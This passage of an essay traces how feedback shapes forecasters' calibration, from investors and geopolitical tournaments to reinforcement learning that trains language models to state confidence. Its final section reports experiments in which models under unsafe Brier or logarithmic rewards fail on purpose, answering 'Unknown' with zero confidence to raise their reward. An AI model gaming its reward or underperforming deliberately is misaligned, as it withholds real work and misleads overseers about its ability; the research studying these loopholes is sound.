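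Seidenfeld also argued that, in the short run, scoring people on calibration alone encourages them to hide what they know. Suppose an analyst has good evidence that ten shares each have an 80% chance of rising. If only six rise, through bad luck, the analyst will look overconfident. The analyst could avoid that risk by adding the ten to a list of a thousand shares and giving every share the average chance of rising. This would probably improve the calibration score, but it would hide the evidence about the ten shares, which was the only information useful to the client.

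In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about what is being forecast, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. But a forecaster who follows a deterministic rule will be badly miscalibrated in a market that falls whenever they give a rise a chance of 50% or more, and rises whenever they give it less.

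Foster and Vohra's solution was to let the forecaster choose partly at random, so that the opponent cannot know exactly which number is coming. A simple version of the method works as follows:

1. The forecaster uses a fixed set of values, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally of how often the market rose after each one.
2. The market cannot rise less than 0% of the time or more than 100% of the time. So somewhere on the scale there must be two neighbouring values, such as 54% and 55%, where rises have been at least as frequent as stated after the lower value and no more frequent than stated after the higher one.
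3. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the two errors. If the market rises, the tally for the higher value improves. If it falls, the tally for the lower value improves. The right odds make the expected gain about equal to the expected harm, whatever the market does.

Over a long enough run, the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies just by keeping a tally, without learning anything about companies or economies. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster understands what they are forecasting.

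Investors get a stream of the prompt, undisputed outcomes that these methods require. The theorems guarantee success only in the long run, and an investor would need hundreds of forecasts at each level of probability to be confident of the result. But the investors in these studies were off by more than a few percentage points, and many would have improved greatly by moving closer to a base rate that they could look up. Unpredictability makes their confidence mistaken, but something else must explain why they stay confident.

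### What keeps investors confident

One likely cause is that investors do not write down probabilities. Yates and colleagues observed that probability forecasts were virtually unknown in everyday finance. An analyst who predicted that a company would earn $1.03 a share, and then saw it earn 98 cents, would know the size of the error but not whether they had been too sure, because they had never said how sure they were. The Denver weather forecasters also saw only the size of their temperature errors, but they had practice giving probabilities for rain.

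Investors also often predict that a share will rise without saying by when. Suppose a share goes up or down by the same amount each month, with equal chances. After a year, it will be above its starting price 39% of the time. But it will be above that price at the end of at least one of the twelve months 77% of the time. An investor who says only that the share will go up, and counts the prediction as correct as soon as it does, will seem to be right about three times in four without any skill.

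Choosing when to sell can distort the record further. Someone who buys ten stocks, of which five rise and five fall, may sell the five winners and wait for the others to recover, so that every sale so far has made a profit. Economists call this habit the disposition effect. It creates selective feedback, as a hiring manager's choices do, but the investor could see the missing outcomes by checking the prices of the stocks they still hold.

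Investors may credit their own skill for gains that come from a rising market. BYU News' *Average investors shouldn't be so confident, BYU study shows* describes research in which Meir Statman, Steven Thorley and Keith Vorkink found that investors trade more after the market has gone up. The researchers' explanation is that people see a good return and conclude that they are good at picking shares. An investor whose shares gain 8% in a year when the market gains 12% has made a profit but done worse than average. Trading is only indirect evidence of confidence, since people may also trade more because they have more money. *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* measured confidence more directly, by comparing professionals' ratings of their own forecasting with their true rank among their peers. Those with recent successes were more overconfident.

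Luck will produce some impressive records. If 1,024 fund managers each have a 50% chance of beating the market every year, about 32 of them will beat it five years in a row. They will probably keep their jobs and attract new clients, while many of the others leave. Kahneman and Klein call the financial industry a rich source of people who have been lucky and think they are skilled. Overconfidence might also help people rise. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks, so they end up either at the top or out of a job, while more cautious ones stay in the middle.

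The evidence for these causes is not equally strong. The tendency of lucky forecasters to outlast unlucky ones cannot explain why students with no record in finance were overconfident. Vague dates and missing numbers cannot explain the finance chiefs' ranges, because the survey asked for figures and set the date. Staël von Holstein's participants also gave numerical forecasts for set dates, and they did not improve even though they received a score every two weeks.

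Most of these people never saw the probabilities they stated compared directly with how often the events happened. The Istanbul students who did see this comparison performed best, which agrees with the general experiments on calibration training. But one good week in Istanbul is weak evidence, and Kahneman's army experience shows that people can see convincing statistics showing that their judgment is poor and still feel sure about the next case.

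Some professionals seem to learn their limits. *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* found that more experienced professionals were less overconfident. According to Notre Dame News' *Financial experts no better than Average Joe investors, new study shows*, Swedish fund managers were no better than other investors at picking shares for their own portfolios. But some of them, particularly the more experienced, changed their holdings after doing badly, which the researcher Andriy Bodnaruk took as a sign that they knew their skills were limited. Experience may have taught them this, or, as with poker players, the most overconfident may have lost their money and left.

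## Geopolitical forecasters and tournament feedback, from 2005

People who forecast world politics get worse feedback than investors do, because a prediction that a government is losing its grip may never clearly come true or fail. In 2005 the American psychologist Philip Tetlock published *Expert Political Judgment*, a long-running study of political experts' forecasts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. They were overconfident by more than 20 points on long-range forecasts in their own fields, but by only about 3 points on short-range forecasts outside their fields. On those short-range forecasts, they were no less accurate than the specialists.

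Tetlock also found that experts took full credit for judgments that later looked wise and explained away their failures. Vague predictions make this easy. But Moore and colleagues point out that besides prompt, clear feedback, the experts lacked rewards for accuracy, training in using probabilities, and practice. Six years later, Tetlock and his colleagues had the chance to provide all of these at once.

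### Making politics easier to score

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an American government agency, began a forecasting tournament between five university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. It did so much better than the other teams that IARPA stopped funding the others after two years.

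IARPA wrote questions with a deadline and clear criteria for judging the answer, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Researchers later used this format to train language models. The agency rejected questions as too easy if the event seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time.

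Forecasters had to give a probability for every possible outcome, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%, which prevents a common mistake. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes an experiment in which some national security officials estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should total 100%, but across the experiment's 280 questions they totalled 110%, because officials tended to believe whichever statement they saw.

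The project used Brier's original 0-to-2 score and averaged it over every day a question was open. Suppose an event happens on the last day of a 100-day question. Someone who said 60% on the first day and never changed the forecast scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. Someone who said 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the last 50 scores 0.32 for the first half and 0.02 for the second, or 0.17 overall. The scoring therefore rewarded people for following the news.

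After the first ten questions had closed, forecasters saw their average score and leaderboard rank, which were updated each time another closed. The project paid a fixed sum for taking part, so accuracy brought only prestige. The regular feedback was an overall score, not a table comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies, so forecasters with poor scores still had to work out what had gone wrong.

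Precise questions do not remove luck either. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a question about whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44, the score for saying 15% every day, which was worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

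### Half a million forecasts

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. They measured confidence as the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only 2.1 percentage points.

The forecasters were least well calibrated when they were certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time. Many of these errors came from people who were certain too early. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

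Moore and colleagues compare their political forecasters to the weather forecasters whom Murphy and Winkler studied. The weather forecasters' average Brier score for the next day's rain was 0.13, while the political forecasters averaged 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. These scores are not directly comparable, because many political outcomes are almost settled by the last day. The calibration curve is better evidence, and it ran close to the diagonal except at the top.

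As with the finance chiefs' forecasts, many people were predicting the same events, so a few surprises could have shifted the overall figure by a point or two. Comparisons between groups of forecasters are more reliable, because a surprise affects every group. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
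|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year, about nine months. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from greater accuracy. Compared with working alone, teamwork raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points and also raised confidence slightly.

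Even the people who worked alone without training were only 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 9 points in a review of earlier studies. Neither training nor teamwork can explain this difference. The forecasters were unusual in that 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on the task. They could also skip questions. Someone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of their group, so they had an incentive to answer only when they expected to beat that score.

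### An hour of training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the training experiment. The training, which never took more than an hour, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. In the first year, another group learned to imagine alternative futures and question their assumptions, much as intelligence agencies already taught their analysts.

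| Year and training | People untrained / trained | Brier score untrained / trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 / 119 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 152 / 113 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 194 / 205 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, expanded | 116 / 97 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, expanded | 131 / 102 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 7% |

The gains were modest but appeared every year. The evidence for them is slightly weaker than random assignment would normally provide, because Chang and colleagues included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who persisted, the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than training.

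Mellers and colleagues found that training improved resolution as well as calibration. In laboratory experiments, feedback on calibration had usually improved only calibration. The tournament training may have done more because it also taught people how to find useful information. For example, a forecaster in 2003 who wondered whether Iraq had nuclear weapons could have begun with the fact that 8 of the world's 194 countries had them or probably had them, a base rate of about 4%, before considering any evidence about Iraq.

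In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts scored better when people said they had compared the event with similar past events, though this is only a correlation. Forecasts scored worst when people said they had reviewed their past mistakes, probably because people review mistakes after doing badly.

### A year's experience made little difference

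Chang and colleagues also concluded that practice improves accuracy, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for training. They measured practice mainly by how many forecasts a person made on each question, and people who made more had better scores. The project did not assign people to update more often, so those who did were presumably more motivated. Updating can also improve a person's score without improving their judgment, because a newer forecast can use newer information.

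Comparing returning forecasters with newcomers is a better test of whether people learned from their results. In the second year, 148 untrained forecasters who had already spent a year forecasting and seeing their scores had an average Brier score of 0.39, the same as 46 untrained newcomers. In the third year, untrained returners did slightly worse than newcomers, although some newcomers may have gained experience on other teams in the tournament. Moore and colleagues also found no significant difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years of experience.

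A year of the tournament may have been too short for forecasters to learn from outcomes, because their initial bias was small and the average forecaster answered only 65 questions. With that many questions, the proportion of correct answers typically differs from its long-run value by about 6 points, so a forecaster could not reliably detect that they were 4 points overconfident. After three years and 195 questions, the typical error would still be about 3.5 points.

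### Teams and superforecasters

Teamwork helped partly by spreading information. In the project's first year, people who could see how others' forecasts were distributed, but couldn't talk to each other, did better than people who worked alone. Teams who could share articles and criticize each other's reasoning did better still. Moore and colleagues suspect that these teams avoided the usual pressure to agree because members met only online and had no shared purpose except accuracy.

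Selection had a more dramatic effect. At the end of the first year, the project took the 60 best forecasters, about 2% of the total, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year they far outperformed everyone else:

| Group in year 2 | Brier score, first week of a question | Brier score, last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
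| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters' scores fell back towards the average after the first year, as they should have if they had been due to luck. The superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, but their accuracy came largely from better resolution. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

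However, the forecasters' skill, effort and teammates all changed at the same time. The project did not keep a randomly chosen half of its best forecasters in ordinary teams, so its results cannot show how much they gained from working with each other.

### Canadian analysts without a scorecard

The clearest challenge to the importance of feedback comes from professionals who received little systematic feedback. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The forecasts came from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10, so "very unlikely" might be 1 out of 10. Outside experts later determined what had happened.

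On the modern scale, the Brier score was

0.016 (reliability) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the best forecasters in Tetlock's study accounted for about 20%. The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which averaged 7.6 points. Senior analysts were better than junior analysts at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, but they were just as underconfident.

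Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and found the same pattern. American results are less consistent. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites two studies. In one, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from US intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. In the other, which covered 99 forecasts, American analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

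### Accountability, easy questions or cautious wording

Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as an explanation. Experts in academic studies know that a researcher will analyse their forecasts anonymously, but an intelligence analyst has to defend each one to a manager and to sceptical officials. The analysts were more underconfident about subjects that mattered more to policymakers, as one would expect if they feared the consequences of a mistake. But they seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they were not merely hedging.

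Accountability also brought other people's knowledge into the forecasts. A manager reviewed each one, and analysts usually consulted colleagues and other officials. The Canadian forecasts were therefore more like a tournament team's than a lone expert's. But the American analysts presumably answered to managers too, so accountability does not guarantee good calibration.

The Canadian analysts' forecasts may also have been easy. IARPA chose difficult questions for its tournament, but the analysts wrote their own statements, including one that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, and analysts who are right 94% of the time are overconfident only if their average confidence exceeds 94%.

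Mandel and Barnes reject this explanation because analysts were more underconfident about harder forecasts (a median of 10.6 points) than easier ones (4.4 points). They again found no support for it in their 2017 study, partly because reports' main conclusions, known as key judgments, were as accurate as other forecasts. These comparisons weaken the explanation but do not rule it out, because the area under the ROC curve was still 0.91 for the harder forecasts, so even those may have been easy by the tournament's standards.

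The high uncertainty term does not settle the matter either, because it shows only that about 40% or 60% of the forecast events happened. An analyst can word a forecast about a secure president as a statement that the president will stay in power or will be overthrown. A mixture of such statements would come true about half the time, even if every one were easy to judge.

Cautious wording could have affected the results. Analysts used words such as "could" or "might" without a number in about 16% of their forecasts, and about 20% of the numerical ones were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes left both kinds out of their main analysis. When they added the vague forecasts with partial scores for the outcomes, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they counted forecasts without numbers as 50%, it was 0.097. Both scores are still very good, so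 leaving these forecasts out cannot explain the analysts' accuracy.

The scale's wording may also explain some of the underconfidence. "Almost certain" meant 9 out of 10, and the scale had no value between 9 and 10. An analyst who was 97% sure, but did not want to claim complete certainty, would have looked 7 percentage points underconfident even if 97% was accurate.

### Officials and analysts outside their offices

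Survey respondents have no managers or drafts, and they cannot choose what to forecast. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries made 63,130 quick judgments, mostly about current facts in world affairs. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, so they would have done better by always saying 50%.

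These officials were a different group from the Canadian analysts, and they put less effort into a survey than into their work. But their results make it unlikely that a career in national security is enough to make people cautious. Before answering, a randomly selected group of the officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Much laboratory training has also mostly lowered people's confidence.

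Kelly and Mandel's tests of Canadian analysts bear more directly on accountability. The researchers had expected the analysts to be overconfident about city populations, because nobody would hold them responsible for the answers. The analysts were underconfident about true-or-false statements, by an average of 12 points across the tests before and after their calibration course, which suggests that caution may have become a habit. But they were not underconfident when giving ranges, a task less like their usual work. Years of intelligence experience had no significant relationship with calibration on either task.

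The course made the analysts more underconfident, so similar training could worsen the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports, which were already underconfident. Mandel and Barnes showed that replacing 75% with 90% and 90% with 100%, with matching changes at the low end of the scale, would have cut the average calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6. But they chose these replacements after seeing the outcomes, and the same correction could fail if the analysts' habits or subjects changed.

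### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The Canadian forecasts are good evidence that people can be fairly well calibrated without regular reports on their calibration, but much weaker evidence that they can be so without learning the outcomes. An analyst who follows a country every day will notice whether it has gone to war, even if nobody records a score. The analysts lacked a summary that could have revealed their underconfidence. Each had made only about 100 forecasts on average, too few to measure calibration precisely at each level of confidence, but their employer had more than 1,500.

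The tournament also suggests that forecasters can be well calibrated before they get feedback. In the first month, they were 59% confident on average and right 57% of the time, although most questions took months to close. IARPA released only four or five questions a week, so the close match could have been luck. If it was not, the forecasters' education, the design of the questions or knowing that their forecasts would be scored must have helped before the scores could.

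Scores alone were not enough to make people improve. Untrained forecasters who had seen a year of results did no better than newcomers, while an hour of training made a measurable difference. Moore and colleagues suspect that feedback helped people retain their training, but they could not test this because every forecaster in the tournament received scores.

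## Training language models to state their chance of being right, 2022 to 2026

A language model in training gets more forceful feedback than forecasters got from their scores in the political tournament. A program scores thousands of the model's answers and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. No separate record of results is needed, because each adjustment changes the weights slightly to reflect them. But the usual score does not depend on the model's stated confidence, and training can directly improve calibration only with a score that does.

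### A reward that ignores confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and a grader scores the answers. For mathematics and factual questions, the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average whether the model calls it 30% likely or certain, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence accurately. Admitting ignorance earns 0, so the reward also encourages guessing.

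The first stage of training suits calibration better. A model learns to predict the next word in a text, and a logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, penalizes poor predictions. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. The same year, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Their target for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on a group of similar questions, which resembles performance feedback.

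Later stages of training seem to harm calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that reinforcement learning often does so. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that, in models trained on human feedback, the confidence the models stated was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. But later studies found that the stated numbers were also too high, even in models that reason at length before answering. Some of these models became more overconfident the longer they reasoned.

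An experiment by Damani and colleagues shows that the standard reward, which depends only on correctness, can fail completely to teach a model how confident to be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. With the standard reward, accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The Brier score for the model's stated confidence was 0.37, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% every time and being wrong on 37% of the questions. The ROC area was 0.50, so stated confidence did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

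### Paying for an honest number

Damani and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward. If q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and an incorrect one loses 0.64. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

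The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. An honest report is then worth p², which is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance. The model therefore earns more both by choosing the answer more likely to be right and by stating that chance honestly.

The point for correctness is essential. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest report of 50% confidence on an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. A weather forecaster cannot improve a score this way, because the forecast does not affect the weather. A model chooses its own answer, so it can bring about the failure it predicts, much as the waiter in Einhorn and Hogarth's example brought about the tips he predicted.

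Even with a point added for correctness, some proper scores can still give a model more for failing on purpose than for answering honestly. Under a logarithmic score, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and an incorrect one earns ln(1 − q). At p = 0.5, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while failing on purpose and reporting q = 0 earns 0. The same problem arises if the Brier penalty is doubled. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under each formula.

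| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Double Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model gets a higher average reward by failing deliberately than by making an honest attempt when its chance of success is below 50% with the double penalty, or below about 65% with the logarithmic one.

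In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved a condition that identifies such loopholes. Under any proper reward, a model can gain by failing on purpose if an incorrect answer earns more than a correct one when the stated confidence is close to zero. The single Brier penalty just passes this test because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. The double penalty fails because the correct answer earns −1 while the incorrect one earns 0. The logarithmic penalty also fails, because the correct answer's loss grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

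The same safe reward also follows from a rule about when to keep quiet. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a user who wants an answer only if the model is at least t sure. A correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering pays only when the chance of success exceeds t. Now let t be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A model that states a confidence q answers whenever t is below q and abstains otherwise. Its average reward is

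q + (q − q²) = 2q − q² if the answer is correct

−q + (q − q²) = −q² if it is incorrect

Damani and colleagues used exactly these rewards. The averaging mattered in practice. Wu and colleagues first tried stating a different t in each prompt, but the trained model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the value of t, and it abstained too often even when mistakes carried no penalty.

### Failing on purpose

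Tan and colleagues tested whether models would really exploit the loopholes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with each reward on several sets of questions. On HotpotQA questions with some of the sources removed, it answered the following percentages correctly:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
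| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. We would expect this if it was giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would count as a perfect response if only calibration were checked.

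The loss of accuracy varied greatly between question sets. On DeepMath, a hard mathematics set, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost nothing, while the model trained only for correctness solved 39% to 53% of the problems. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. The model trained with it still solved 27% of the hardest BigMath problems, compared with 32% for the model trained only for correctness, although in theory a model trained with this penalty should give up on nearly all of them. Models evidently do not always learn to exploit an unsafe reward, and Damani and colleagues had also found no clear evidence of exploitation when they tried such rewards. Developers can easily remove most of the danger by shrinking the logarithmic penalty. Cutting it to about a fifth of its size left accuracy almost unchanged on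 every set.

Safe rewards can still differ in the errors they produce. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalize a slight overstatement of confidence less than an equal understatement, and others that do the reverse. Under all of them, a model earns the most by stating its actual confidence, but models trained with rewards that penalized overstatement less were generally more overconfident than the others. A forecaster who fears missing a storm faces similarly lopsided penalties, but they come from outside the scoring rule.

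### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Several training methods use the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues trained one model on the altered HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on mathematics.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Their model first answers a question, then assigns a probability to each possible confidence statement from 0% to 100%. Training lowers the average Brier penalty across these statements, weighted by their probabilities. Because the penalty applies only to the confidence statement, after the answer is fixed, training doesn't reward deliberately wrong answers. The method needed only 2,000 questions, with one answer to each, and about four minutes on four processors.

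*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) added a second number alongside the model's confidence in its answer: its confidence in its reasoning. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The penalty is for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is incorrect.

With these extra penalties, a model no longer scores best by reporting its honest estimate. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would score best by claiming 40% for its answer and 20% for its reasoning. Smaller weights would produce a smaller understatement. This bias may be useful in models that are usually overconfident, but it works by lowering their stated confidence, not by better separating right answers from wrong ones.

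The table compares each model before and after training. Calibration error, where lower is better, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped by stated confidence. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version.

| Method and training questions | Familiar tasks: calibration error | Familiar tasks: ROC area | Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: ROC area |
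|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| ConfTuner with Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |
| RL-ARC with Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
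| RL-ARC with Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.15 | 0.51 → 0.83 | 0.34 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.69 |

Damani and colleagues found that models trained to state their confidence were about as accurate as models trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, the model trained to state its confidence was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for its counterpart. On mathematics, the figures were 72.7% and 72.9%. On unfamiliar tasks, the HotpotQA model that stated its confidence did slightly better than its counterpart (56.2% against 53.9%), and the mathematics model did slightly worse (50.9% against 52.5%).

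Lee and Lee repeated the method on a wider range of mathematics tests and found that it lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while RL-ARC lowered it by less than half a point. The model that Wu and colleagues trained solved 39.5% of 100 very hard competition problems, compared with 36.1% for a model trained only for correctness.

Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on confidence had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

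### Better discrimination or lower numbers

Much of the improvement comes from relabelling, as in the human experiments. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness had a Brier score of 0.37, and confidence training improved this to 0.21. A model that was right 63% of the time and gave 63% as its confidence on every question would have scored 0.23. Only the last 0.02 of the gain therefore required telling right answers from wrong ones.

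The models also got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which people given only calibration feedback generally did not. But several of the models could barely do this at first. A model that assigns 100% to nearly every answer has an ROC area close to 0.50, and any variation in the right direction will raise it. Models that could already discriminate tended to gain less. The ROC area of ConfTuner's Llama model rose from 0.69 to 0.74 on HotpotQA, and that of Qwen3-8B rose by 0.04 on unfamiliar tasks.

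The main exception is mathematics. On the hard competition problems, Wu and colleagues' training raised their model's ROC area from 0.72 to 0.90, while training for correctness alone raised it to 0.79. A long mathematical solution can contain signs of error, such as a contradiction or a step that rests on a guess, and a model may learn to lower its confidence when they appear. There are fewer such signs when a model only half remembers a fact.

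Separate models can learn to assess answers almost as well, so the skill may have little to do with self-knowledge. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the answers of a model trained only for correctness. On familiar mathematics, it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model that judged itself, with an ROC area of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Li and colleagues had their small Llama model rate answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model. Across five sets of questions, the small model's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.10 and an ROC area of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. The small model was probably judging which questions were hard, which a separate model can do.

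### What transfers

This training transferred to new tasks better than most calibration training of people has, but the size of the benefit depends on the measure. Calibration error fell on unfamiliar tasks for every method in the table, while the evidence on discrimination is mixed. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model kept almost all its discrimination on six unfamiliar question sets. Their separate judge did not, and its ROC area fell to 0.58, or to 0.55 when the judge had been trained on mathematics.

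Lee and Lee reproduced the calibration result but found hardly any improvement in discrimination. Their model became less confident on unfamiliar questions, but hardly better at telling which of its answers were wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the reward of Damani and colleagues and tested it on six unfamiliar sets. Calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but the ROC area rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. With RL-ARC, calibration error fell further, to 0.16, and the ROC area was again 0.54. The Brier score with RL-ARC was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always saying 50%.

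A test of the separate parts of RL-ARC supports the same conclusion. Training with only the penalty for confident reasoning behind wrong answers gave the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar tasks (0.15), but the ROC area was 0.53, the same as before training.

When Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, some of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones transferred, but the appropriate level of confidence did not. The ROC area rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.46 was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger Google model. But Gemini answered 55% correctly and was nearly always certain, while the small model must have stated around 50% confidence on average for answers that were almost always wrong. Its Brier score was 0.34, and saying 6% every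 time would have given a better score, under 0.06. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers independently of knowledge, but the model was overconfident here because nothing in the mathematics training had shown it how little it knew about obscure facts.

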